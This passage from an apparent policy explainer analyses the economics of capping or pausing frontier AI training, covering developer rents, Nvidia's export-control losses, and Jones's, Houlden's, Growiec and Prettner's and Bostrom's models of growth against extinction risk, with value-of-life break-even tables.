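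### Who profits under a cap

A company earns an economic rent when its profit exceeds what it needs to stay in business. A cap could create rents for today's leading developers, because a newcomer could never beat them with a better model and might struggle to afford the required testing and licenses. The leading developers would also save on research, which accounted for most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

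The rents might not last. In an invented example, a developer has $60 billion of revenue and spends $20 billion on running its models and $35 billion on training and research, leaving a profit of $5 billion. Under a cap it needs only $5 billion for research, so its profit rises to $35 billion. But its best model stops improving while competitors' models approach the same ceiling. Some of those competitors will be open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run. If competition halves the developer's prices and its sales volume stays the same, revenue falls to $30 billion and profit returns to $5 billion. Any further fall in prices would leave the developer worse off than it was without the cap.

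Businesses are already turning to cheaper models, including open-weight ones. MacCarthy and Klaus report that spending on Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. A developer with few buyers for its best model has less to lose from a cap at that level, but it also can't charge much for being at the frontier.

A common ceiling lets rivals catch up, as in the example of China and the United States, whereas a rule that froze each developer at its own best model would protect the leaders and keep their prices higher. Unlike the first year's savings on research, those higher prices would be a transfer from customers to developers.

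Companies that build products on top of AI models would mostly like the common ceiling, because it makes their main input cheaper. It also helps established software firms by easing investors' fear that AI will replace their products. That fear had lowered their share prices, which is probably why Intuit, Adobe and Autodesk rose in September. A start-up whose product will work only with next year's models would lose, and the 44 percent fall for AI applications in the investor's model seems to be based on such companies.

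Savings like these make some people suspicious of developers who ask for limits. Hsiao (2026) writes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could relieve financial pressure on the labs, though there is no public evidence that costs motivated the September calls for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over those calls. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

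The suit rests on a sound economic idea. In the two-company example, an agreement not to train raises both firms' profits and leaves customers with worse models, much as a cartel does by restricting supply. The natural reply is that there was no agreement. Executives said a slowdown would be good, but none announced one, as Luria had observed four days earlier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. US courts have also long protected companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A limit imposed by governments would therefore carry much less legal risk for developers than a private deal, whatever it did to their profits.

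### What an actual restriction cost Nvidia

Nvidia, the largest chip company, has already faced a binding restriction once. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a license to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules, and was left with stock and supplier contracts for a chip that had few other buyers. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter. It had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but reused some materials.

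Nvidia lost more in sales than in the write-down. It said that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These figures are revenue, so the lost profit was smaller. Some of that profit went to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, so that part was a transfer.

Nvidia's shares fell 6.9 percent on April 16, the first trading day after it disclosed the charge. The fall erased about $190 billion of market value, some 40 times the charge. The restriction caused only part of the fall, because the Nasdaq also dropped 3.1 percent that day on worries about tariffs. If Nvidia's shares tend to move twice as much as the index (a *β* of 2), the restriction caused hardly any of it. The shares had more than recovered by the end of May because customers elsewhere were buying every chip Nvidia could make.

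A global training limit would remove that cushion because it would reduce demand in every country at once. However, chips built for training can also run inference for customers anywhere, while the H20 had lost the one market it was made for.

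## Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

To weigh lost output against a chance of human extinction, economists measure both in utility, a number for how well off people are. In the best-known model of this kind, Charles Jones of Stanford asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it rich but might kill everyone. He described the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024.

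### Putting a number on being alive

In Jones's first model, a living person who consumes *c* a year gets this much utility each year:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + ln *c*, if *γ* = 1

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*), if *γ* is more than 1

The parameter *γ* measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model assigns death a utility of zero. When *γ* is above 1, the term containing *c* is negative, so without the constant *ū* every life would have a lower utility than death.

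Jones sets *ū* from the value of a statistical life. A VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 each, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. In the model, that ratio is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. If today's US average counts as 1, a ratio of 6 requires *ū* to be 6 when *γ* = 1, 7 when *γ* = 2 and 6.5 when *γ* = 3.

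### The stopping rule

While society uses the AI, consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10 percent a year, and each year carries a risk *δ* of extinction. Without the AI, nothing grows. After *T* years of use, consumption is e^(*gT*) times its starting level and the chance of survival is e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Society then picks the *T* that gives the highest expected utility:

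e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

At the best *T*, one more year adds as much as it takes away, so *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = *δ* × *u*(*c*). Dividing both sides by *δ* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the rule for when to stop:

*v*(*c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent in its first year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The value of life relative to consumption, *v*, is initially 6, so the expected loss is 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop once it reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent in the first year, and society should never start.

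A risk above 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year, therefore rules out the AI for any value of *γ*. With growth of 5 percent, closer to Moll and Imas's baseline, the limit would be 0.8 percent. Valuing a year of life at $1.5 million, the US health department's highest figure, would lower the limit to 0.27 percent even with 10 percent growth.

The discount rate doesn't appear in the rule because the gain in consumption and the loss of life would both be permanent, so discounting shrinks them equally.

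### A case to check by hand

With *γ* = 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, at which point consumption has grown about 55-fold. If consumption grows 10 percent a year, this takes 40 years.

| Years of AI use | Consumption (today = 1) | Utility of survivors | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 100% | 6.00 |
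| 20 | 7.4 | 8 | 82% | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 10 | 67% | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 12 | 55% | 6.59 |

A society with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With stronger risk aversion it would stop much earlier:

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption when AI use stops | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 96% |
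| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 98% |

### Why the curve matters so much

With *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are. With *γ* = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so the first doubling raises it from 6 to 6.5, the second adds only 0.25, and no amount of consumption raises it above 7. Extinction would eliminate all of this utility. A richer society therefore loses more from extinction and gains less from further growth, because people who can already buy most of what they want benefit mainly from living longer.

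In that case, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, so society should refuse any risk above one in seven. With *γ* = 1, society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, which is a reason to take the rows for *γ* = 2 and *γ* = 3 more seriously.

In the model, poorer people accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. With *γ* = 2, someone consuming half the US average would accept an initial risk of up to 4 percent a year. But at a seventh of US consumption, about $5,700 a year, the formula puts the value of life at zero, which implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. Because the formula's constant was fitted to Americans, it can't be used to determine how much risk the world's poorest countries should accept.

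### When AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, AI can reduce deaths from causes other than extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Society chooses once between never using the AI and adopting it permanently, with the whole extinction risk faced immediately. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

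| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for *γ* = 2 is easy to reproduce. If *m* is the yearly death rate and the discount rate (after subtracting births) is 1 percent, total utility is

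7 ÷ (0.01 + *m*) − 1 ÷ (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

Without AI, expected lifetime utility is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, it is 341.7, so society breaks even at an extinction risk of 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, utility is 458 and the break-even risk rises to 29 percent.

Growth has little to do with that jump. An AI that halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent would still justify a risk of 26 percent. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because a person who avoids cancer and a person who avoids being killed by AI have gained the same thing. (Bostrom builds on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.)

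Halving the death rate would mean an average life of 200 years, though, which is a lot to expect. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 110 years and brought 10 percent growth, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of 9.3 percent. The medical gain also counts in favor of taking the risk only if society can't get it more safely. Specialized models exempt from a cap might deliver part of it, as might a later, better-tested frontier model.

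The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, makes the same objection to the all-or-nothing choice. A technology that made life ten times better would be worth a 90 percent chance of extinction if there were no other way to get it, but most people who worry about AI want to develop it more slowly and carefully rather than give it up. Ord adds that even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay. How long depends on the discount rate, which no longer cancels out because a delay affects only the earlier years.

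### Houlden's pause

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* changes Jones's first model in two ways. He lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year when nobody is using the AI, and he lets society pause for safety research before using it.

Ordinary growth alone makes a big difference. With *γ* just above 1, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, Houlden finds that society should use the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk it accepts from 31 to 14 percent. With *γ* at 2 or 3, it should no longer use the AI at all.

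For *γ* = 1, the new stopping rule is short enough to write down. If *g0* is ordinary growth and *ρ* is the discount rate:

*v*(*c*) + *g0* ÷ *ρ* = (*g* − *g0*) ÷ *δ*

The benefit of AI is now only the growth it adds, 8 points instead of 10. Extinction is also a greater loss, because it would end future ordinary growth. At a 5 percent discount rate, the rule becomes 6 + ln *c* + 0.4 = 8, which gives 16 years of use, close to Houlden's figure.

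Houlden's calculations for a pause assume that AI brings 30 percent growth and that the yearly extinction risk would be 1 percent without a pause. He first modeled a six-month pause that cut this risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare, the discounted total of expected utility, by up to 3.27 percent when risk aversion was weak, but lowered it in every case with stronger risk aversion.

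He then let society choose the length of the pause, assuming that each year of waiting reduces the later risk by about 10 or 20 percent. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years under weak risk aversion, but none when *γ* was 2 or 3. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. With the corrected code, a pause is also optimal when *γ* is 2 or 3.

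The benefit can still be small. With *γ* = 2, a 4 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best pause lasts about five years and raises welfare by only 0.2 percent. Without a pause, a society this cautious would use the AI for only three or four years, at a total risk of 3.3 percent. After the pause it would use the AI for longer, so the total risk falls only to 2.8 percent. On the same assumptions, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk to 0.95 percent would also raise welfare slightly, so Houlden's uncorrected six-month results deserve some doubt too.

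These results depend on how quickly a pause makes AI safer, and the 10 and 20 percent figures are assumptions. Houlden expects a pause to achieve little unless people invest in safety research during it.

### Learning before it is too late to turn back

Society might also use a delay to find out whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors using it cannot switch back and will continue to suffer damage.

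In their main example, people start with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has about a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year is mildly reassuring. After 20 quiet years the belief has fallen to 8.4 percent, and after 40 to 3.3 percent. A sector should switch when

this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of what the sector would lose

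If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the new one produces 13 percent more after 20 years. The chance of a disaster in that year is 8.4 percent × 5 percent, or 0.42 percent, and if one happened, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. In the least dangerous sector, the damage would equal everything the sector produces, a loss worth 50 years of its old output. The expected loss is therefore about 10.5 percent of a year's output, less than the 13 percent gain, so this sector should switch. In the most dangerous sector, the damage would be five times what the sector produces. Its expected loss is 78 percent of a year's output, so it should wait.

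Full adoption takes about 40 years in this example, but almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive because the damage grows with the technology's power. It also brings the growth rate closer to the 4 percent discount rate, so output in the distant future counts for more and a few years of delay matter less.

That result holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the new technology's output. When the damage would be smaller, faster progress makes it best to adopt the technology faster, though Acemoglu and Lensman still find that adoption should be gradual.

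They also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that this assumption is important, because faster adoption can be better if regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, especially where people can reverse the adoption.

Neither kind of learning helps much with a danger that appears only in AI models stronger than today's. Twenty years without a disaster from existing chatbots would provide little evidence about the safety of a system that could outwit its developers, and nobody would survive an extinction to switch back. Jones's model therefore supports restricting AI's use in dangerous sectors more strongly than limiting frontier training. It would support a training limit more strongly if each new AI model provided evidence about the danger of the next.

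### Future people, firms and the missing risk estimate

Future generations count in Jones's second model, but how much depends on the discount rate and the birth rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that with a positive discount rate, faster growth now may outweigh even certain extinction later. When Jones lowers the discount rate to give future generations more weight, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with *γ* = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate instead raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

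The 91 percent figure comes partly from assuming a constant birth rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones argues that this assumption isn't essential. In his example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction far worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Giving extra weight to that loss would lower the acceptable risks.

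In Jones's model, a single planner who cares about everyone decides when to stop, and companies play no part. In practice, AI developers make many of the decisions. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones warns that entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

Competition can make the problem worse even if developers are as cautious as everyone else. Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market exceeds a certain size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. So even if a model finds that society should take some risk, that does not justify leaving the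 choice to the companies.

The largest gap is the lack of a reliable estimate of the risk. Jones says his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", yet with *γ* = 1 society should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent and never if it is 2 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of extinction risk from a survey of experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to 20 percent to allow for lesser disasters. Jones's second model calculates the highest acceptable risk instead of assuming one, but anyone using that figure still needs an estimate to compare it with. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones again has to assume a risk, and also how far spending would reduce it.

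## Pricing extinction risk with the value of a statistical life and a discount rate

A society that decides to build powerful AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones's 2025 paper on AI's existential risk uses the VSL to work out how much it should pay. The same method shows how much output a pause could cost and still be worthwhile.

### $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. For a 1 percent risk of death, that implies a payment of

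$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

This amount is more than a year's US GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000, but it covers a person's whole remaining life, so people could pay it over time. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that paying 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate.

For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP limiting Covid, which killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

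### How much safety the money buys

People should pay the full $100,000 only if it removes the whole risk. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, which would happen after ten years. Jones assumes that no amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent.

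Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The figure falls to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable. If only a tenth is avoidable, or a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the avoidable part, society should spend nothing. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs for each of three cases:

| Case | Average spending, share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
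| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 0–2%, only living people count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Same risk, plus one future population of equal size | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk of 0–10%, only living people count | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

But the model seems to mix up its units, with an equation that counts the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, while Jones estimates that people would pay at most 0.6 years of GDP to remove all the avoidable risk.

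A direct check gives the same answer. The average American would have 30 years left to live when the risk arrives, so Jones lowers the VSL to $7.5 million. Cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is then worth about $19,000 per person, but it costs a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person. With consistent units, optimal spending in the central case is zero. A rough recalculation of the first row of simulations gives positive spending in only about one run in six.

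Jones's conclusion could still be right if safety work is cheaper than he assumes. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP removed half the avoidable risk, the corrected equation would support spending about 2 percent of GDP a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic than that. They expect spending $400 billion on AI, pandemic and nuclear war risks to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which makes each dollar about 30 times as effective as in Jones's central case.

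Nobody has good evidence on how much each dollar spent on AI safety reduces extinction risk. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) calls this the missing piece, and worries that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could make matters worse.

### The break-even cost of a pause

Jones lists slowing down among the possible ways to reduce the risk. A pause costs output instead of money from a budget, but the comparison is the same:

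break-even loss per person = VSL × fall in the risk of extinction

The table values a statistical life at $10 million, which is Jones's figure, and at $14.2 million, which is the 2025 figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The last column spreads the $10 million over the 40 years an average American has left, assuming 2 percent annual income growth and a 5 percent discount rate.

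| Fall in extinction risk | Break-even loss per American, VSL of $10 million | Same, VSL of $14.2 million | Equivalent loss of income for 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | $1,420 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | $14,200 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 points | $50,000 | $71,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 point | $100,000 | $142,000 | 4.8% |

If firms keep adopting existing models and a one-year pause in training has a one-time cost of $120 billion, the loss is about $350 per American. The pause would then break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 28,000.

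The more a delay costs, the more it must reduce extinction risk to be justified. In Sytsma's median run, without ordinary growth, a one-year delay costs about 0.4 years of GDP, or $36,000 per person, so it would have to reduce risk by 0.36 percentage points. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, a one-year delay lowers output by 3.3 percent. If that loss lasted for 40 years, the delay would have to reduce risk by 0.7 percentage points.

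The costs of limiting AI also include delayed medical progress. If AI would double the speed of that progress, a one-year delay would reduce each person's life expectancy by about 0.1 years, the same expected loss as a 0.25 percent risk of losing 40 years. Because both losses are measured in years of life, comparing them does not depend on the value of a statistical life.

All of this depends on how much risk a year of delay removes, which the VSL can't tell anyone.

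### Growiec and Prettner's planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether humanity should develop transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no risk. If it is developed, it takes over the economy's main decisions and either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow by 30 percent a year forever.

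The planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. If *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, utility is

*u* = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √*C*)

As in Jones's 2024 model, death counts as zero and utility has a ceiling, which here is 2. Adding up discounted utility gives about 66.429 without the AI and 66.615 with a safe one. The highest extinction risk worth taking is therefore

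1 − 66.429 ÷ 66.615 = 0.28 percent

(One passage in the paper says 0.0028 percent, but its table and its summary of results both support 0.28.)

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make the AI safe if nobody could stop its development. They assume a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the figure is 25 percent.

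This second result uses a risk aversion of 1, so utility has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner link the two 1 percent chances to AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate. But LeCun puts the overall risk below 0.01 percent, whereas this calculation assumes an AI takeover has already happened and uses a combined risk of about 2 percent. The planner's payment is therefore a response to much higher odds than LeCun's.

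### Why the limit is so low

Greater risk aversion lowers the limit on acceptable risk here, as it did in Jones's 2024 model. Yet in that model, a risk of 1.9 percent was acceptable with a risk aversion of 3 and growth of only 10 percent.

The larger reason is that the planner considers people already very well off. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the survival minimum, roughly as if an American could survive on $1 a year. Utility is then at 99.5 percent of its ceiling, and even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 0.36 percent. If the survival minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9 percent.

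The model also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones uses a ratio of about 6, based on the VSL. A ratio of 430 would imply a VSL of about $700 million instead of $10 million. The last column below keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's ratio.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six times consumption |
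| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So 0.28 percent is a poor guide to the risk that people would accept by the standards of US safety policy. A limit of 8 or 16 percent isn't a reason to proceed either, because Ord's objection to all-or-nothing choices still applies.

### From a small private risk to everyone's death

Economists estimate the VSL from small risks, for instance by comparing pay in safe and dangerous jobs. A typical study considers a change of about 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is a hundred times larger.

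In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) warn that the VSL doesn't show what people would pay to avoid certain death or a large chance of it. Martin and Pindyck expect that amount to be much higher than the VSL. But people can't pay more than they have, and a VSL of $10 million is already about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying it by 340 million Americans gives more than 100 years of US GDP, which nobody could pay.

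The amount people might demand to accept a risk has no such limit. Someone who would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death might refuse $1 million to accept a new risk of the same size. If people have a right not to be endangered by AI developers, the amount they would demand is the relevant one, and the break-even table understates what a pause is worth.

The VSL is also estimated from risks that leave other people alive. A worker who takes a dangerous job may expect the extra pay to support a family after a fatal accident, but extinction leaves no family to support. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that having children partly makes up for the risk of individual death, while nothing makes up for extinction. Both points suggest that $10 million is too low for pricing extinction risk.

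The forum post *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric* objects that governments apply the figure only in particular circumstances, and inconsistently. Figures used in health care support this objection. Shulman and Thornley note that US analysts often use a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life, while the lowest health department figure in Clancy's estimate was $282,000. Even at $100,000 per year of healthy life, the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion program are $412 billion, only slightly more than its cost. At $50,000, the benefits would be less than the cost on their most cautious assumptions.

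### Whose value of life

The estimated value of a global pause also depends on which country's VSL is used. If the VSL is proportional to income, a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk is worth about 1.1 years of income in every country, or roughly $130 trillion worldwide. Applying the American VSL to everyone raises the worldwide value to $820 trillion.

The evidence lies between the two. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the VSL rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. That gives a VSL of between $630,000 and $1 million in a country with a hundredth of US income, compared with $100,000 if the VSL were proportional to income. The 60,000 malaria deaths in the earlier example would then be valued at $38 billion to $60 billion instead of $6 billion.

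The higher figures are hard to interpret as amounts people could pay. At a VSL of $1 million, a one-percentage-point fall in risk is valued at $10,000 for a person earning $900 a year, or about 11 years' income. Using one VSL for the whole world avoids valuing lives by income, but the result is then an ethical weight rather than a measure of what people can pay. A treaty could openly adopt it on that basis.

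Governments usually count only the benefits to their own citizens, so each undervalues a global limit. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion program that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, the program would cost the United States more than it would benefit Americans, but it would be worth funding if several countries shared the cost.

### Counting only people alive now

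Shulman and Thornley try to make the case for preventing extinction without relying, as many arguments do, on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Using published estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85 percent, counting AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is about 1 percent.

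Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At a value of a statistical life of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

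Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one that counts all possible future people, which would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters wouldn't accept those sacrifices. Their example is very cautious regulation of technology, which could deprive people now alive of cures for their diseases. A long AI pause could do the same, so it has to pass the same cost-benefit test as any other policy.

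Their cautious assumptions also make that test harder to pass. By their method, a 0.1-point fall in risk is worth about $2,000 per American, a fifth of the figure in the break-even table. A pause that cost $36,000 per person would have to lower the risk by about 1.8 points instead of 0.36.

A cost-benefit analysis of a pause should count the same people in the costs as in the benefits. A permanent loss of output falls mostly on people who aren't born yet. An analyst who counts their lost income but ignores the chance that extinction would prevent them from existing will be biased against a pause.

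Philosophers disagree about whether that chance matters. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) explains that on a strict "person-affecting" view, extinction harms only people already alive, because people who never exist can't be harmed. On the "total" view, the loss of all the worthwhile lives they would have had is a further loss. Someone who holds the total view would accept a much more expensive pause than the table suggests, provided it improved humanity's chance of surviving.

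### A low discount rate works both ways

The Australian Treasury lecture also objects to discounting lives as if they were money. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life 500 years ago would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. This is a reason to use a low rate, but a low rate also gives more weight to the future growth that a pause delays.

Growiec and Prettner's results show both effects, with AI again raising growth to 30 percent:

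| Discount rate | Highest immediate risk, risk aversion of 1 | Highest immediate risk, risk aversion of 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, risk aversion of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

With a risk aversion of 1, a more patient planner takes a larger immediate gamble, because centuries of rapid growth count for more. That growth adds little when risk aversion is 1.5, so greater patience makes the planner more careful. The last column shows that at a 5 percent discount rate, the planner would accept certain extinction after 118 years, because the years beyond that hardly count.

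Whether the benefit of a pause exceeds its cost depends on when the output loss occurs. Suppose the pause removes one percentage point of extinction risk, and a year of life remains worth six times annual consumption. The benefit equals 6 percent of consumption in every future year. If the pause also lowers output by 3 percent forever, the benefit is twice the cost at any discount rate high enough to make both totals finite.

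If the output loss is temporary, a low discount rate favors the pause. With 2 percent growth, the pause's benefit is worth two years of consumption at a 5 percent discount rate and six years at 3 percent. A loss of a third of a year's output over the next few years has about the same present value at either rate.

A low discount rate counts against a pause if the pause permanently lowers output but reduces extinction risk only for the next few decades. It can also count against a pause if AI would make growth permanently faster and people keep valuing extra consumption as they get richer.

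The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that economists discount the future partly because humanity might not be there to enjoy it, so part of the discount rate may reflect extinction risk. If that risk accounts for 1 percentage point of a 3 percent discount rate, permanently halving it lowers the rate to 2.5 percent. An analyst who keeps the rate at 3 percent would then undervalue both humanity's survival and the growth that a pause delays.

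## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The paper measures both gains and losses in years of life, so it doesn't need to assign a monetary value to a life. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, so he doesn't count future generations. On this view, he finds that even a large risk of extinction is often worth taking and that any wait for safer AI should usually be short.

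### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who may die within months without it. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people a day will go on dying of disease, old age and other causes. Some critics instead compare building it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play.

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching today has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

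(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom told readers that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on this basis. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It does not account for who gets the extra years or whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. In the paper, he also says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Like Jones's second model, the calculation compares launching now with never launching, the all-or-nothing choice that Ord objected to.

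### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year. If the share is 10 percent, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 after two, so each year removes fewer percentage points than the last. Meanwhile people keep dying. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m0* − *m1*) ÷ (*m0* + *r*)

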